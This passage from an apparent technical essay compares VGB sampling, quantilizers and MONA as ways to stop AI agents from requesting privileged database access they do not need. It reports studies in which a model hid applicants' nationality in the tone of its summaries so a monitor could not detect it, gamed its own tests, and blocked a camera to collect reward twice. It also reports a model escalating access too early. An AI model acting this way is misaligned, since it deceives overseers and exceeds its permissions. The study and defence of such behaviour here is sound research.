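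Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of finished outputs comes arbitrarily close to the intended one after enough steps, even if the errors in the estimates at intermediate points don't shrink. The proof requires that the estimate stay within a constant factor of the true value everywhere and that the check on finished outputs be exact. The number of steps needed to get a finished output grows with the cube of its length, or with the square in an improved version.

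For an agent, this would mean a judge could overrate every state with access by, say, 50% without changing how often completed runs use that access. The result would correct the scoring error described in claim (b), but it would not remove the small increase that comes from access really raising the chance of success.

The experiments tested VGB on text generation, not on agents' actions. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct mix of test lengths better than sampling without backtracking, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods did about equally well on the mix of data types. VGB also produced more coherent sentences when it had to avoid the letter "e". These gains generally required more computation. A text generator can backtrack simply by deleting text, but an agent has to reset its environment and may already have requested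 access on the branch it abandons.

#### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also draws at random. It ranks the possible steps by expected value and samples only from the top fraction $q$ of the proposing model's probability. No step can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the model alone, so if the model's steps cause an average harm of $c$, the quantilizer's steps cause an average harm of at most $c/q$.

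*Embedded Agency* explains that quantilising is appealing because a designer can trust a class of actions without trusting each one. It also asks how anyone would estimate the model's expected harm or decide what risk is acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly leaves open how the designer should choose the threshold that its quantilising agents need.

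A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, so scoring slightly higher raises an option's probability as much as scoring much higher. The table shows how often each method chooses access in the manager change if the scores are exact, treating the route as one choice made with three steps left.

| Method | Form works, model asks 5% of the time | Form works, model asks 60% | Form is down, model asks 5% |
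|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing model alone | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Best of five | 23% | 99% | 23% |
| Best of five, privilege cost 0.1 | almost 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.2$ | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| In proportion to value | 5% | 60% | 100% |

Keeping the search close to the proposing model is only as safe as the model itself. If the model already requests access 60% of the time, sampling in proportion to value doesn't correct that tendency, and the quantilizer requests access every time because the whole top fifth consists of access requests. Rates like this are plausible after an error, since Qwen3-8B escalated too early in more than half of the scenarios in ToolPrivBench. In that case, retraining the model would help more than keeping the search close to it. Randomness alone also doesn't remove the tendencies described in the power-seeking theorems. Turner and Tadepalli show that their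 counting result also covers quantilizers that treat all outcomes as equally likely beforehand.

Sampling also combines well with a penalty for using privileged access. VGB accepts any final score that isn't negative, so a developer could score a successful run that used database access at a tenth of one that didn't. Access would then appear in about 0.5% of finished runs in the table's first case, 13% in the second and still 100% when the form is down. However, sampling whole attempts and keeping each with a probability equal to its score would take about 200 attempts on average to finish the task when the form is down, far too many for a live personnel system.

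### Approving the step instead of its outcome

All these methods still give a step credit for what it later makes possible. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, removes that credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it for training agents by reinforcement learning. The agent learns to take the step with the highest immediate reward plus approval:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\bigl[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\bigr]$$

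The reward $r^I$ is for the step itself, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer can think far ahead but must not base its approval on what actually happened afterwards.

Ordinary training rewards an agent for requesting database access if the later write succeeds. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on the overseer's approval when the agent makes it. If the overseer considers the request unjustified while the form is untried, the agent has no incentive to learn to make it, even if the write would have succeeded.

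Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks where ordinary training tends to produce unwanted behaviour. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, better set.

In another task, the model had to summarise loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality could not detect. Nationality did not affect the model's decisions when it was trained with MONA.

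The remaining task was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent, which had ideal approval, in none. In small trial runs where the approval came from a learned model, the MONA agent still did not cheat, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

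#### Approval in a tree search

A search could use the same idea by having an overseer rate each proposed step before the agent takes any of them, then choosing the one rated highest. WebOperator already uses a checklist to rate steps in advance, but it rates them for progress on the task, not for whether the agent needs the authority.

The usual value estimates wouldn't be suitable for approving actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on continuations that a fixed copy of the model ran to the end, the loan agent went back to encoding nationality. Values averaged from rollouts, like those in AgentRM, depend on outcomes in the same way. If the score for requesting access is based on how often later writes succeeded, the 0.017 advantage returns.

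An overseer that only predicts success has the same problem, because it will correctly rate access slightly higher than the form. The overseer also has to judge whether the step is appropriate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA doesn't prevent a single bad step that earns approval, and requesting access takes only one step. The agent would still have an incentive to make the request *sound* necessary.

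An agent trained with MONA misses plans that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and which MONA would probably not have learned. They consider the method unnecessary for current systems except in special cases, such as when even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. The web search scored five percentage points lower when it looked only one step ahead, which hints at how much a shorter horizon might reduce performance. However, the judge in that search saw the result of each step, and an approval overseer would not.

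### When the task needs the access

One objection to this is that tasks often require the agent to gain options. A search that avoids gaining them would fail many of the tasks in *ComplexMCP*, where one tool often works only after another has been used.

In clear cases, access is worth much more when it is needed than when it isn't. In the manager change example, access is worth 0.017 when the form works and 0.99 when it doesn't, so a wide range of penalties would discourage unneeded access without ruling out needed access. A conditional exclusion instead allows access only when there is evidence that it is needed, which takes a few more steps.

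Penalising each permission works less well for tasks that need many of them. If each permission lowers the score by 0.1, ten necessary permissions cancel the whole reward for the task, and finishing it scores no higher than failing without using any permissions. A developer could penalise only permissions beyond an approved list for each kind of task, but someone has to write the list, and it will be least complete for unusual tasks.

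In an intermediate case, the form works only 30% of the time, so three tries succeed 65.7% of the time, while getting access first still succeeds 99% of the time. The search will still get access if the penalty for doing so is 0.1, but not if it is 0.4. The right penalty depends on how much damage a mistaken write could do, which the chance of success does not measure.

The decision is easier if the agent has a third choice, which is to stop and report the obstacle to a person. Suppose the search scores reporting at 0.6. With a privilege penalty of 0.5, the form scores 0.973 when it works, so the agent uses it. When the form is down, database access scores only 0.49, so the agent reports the problem. The personnel department then decides whether the job justifies database access, and the record can't change until it replies. An approved way to report obstacles also made shortcuts rarer in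 the follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, though the agents there did not search.
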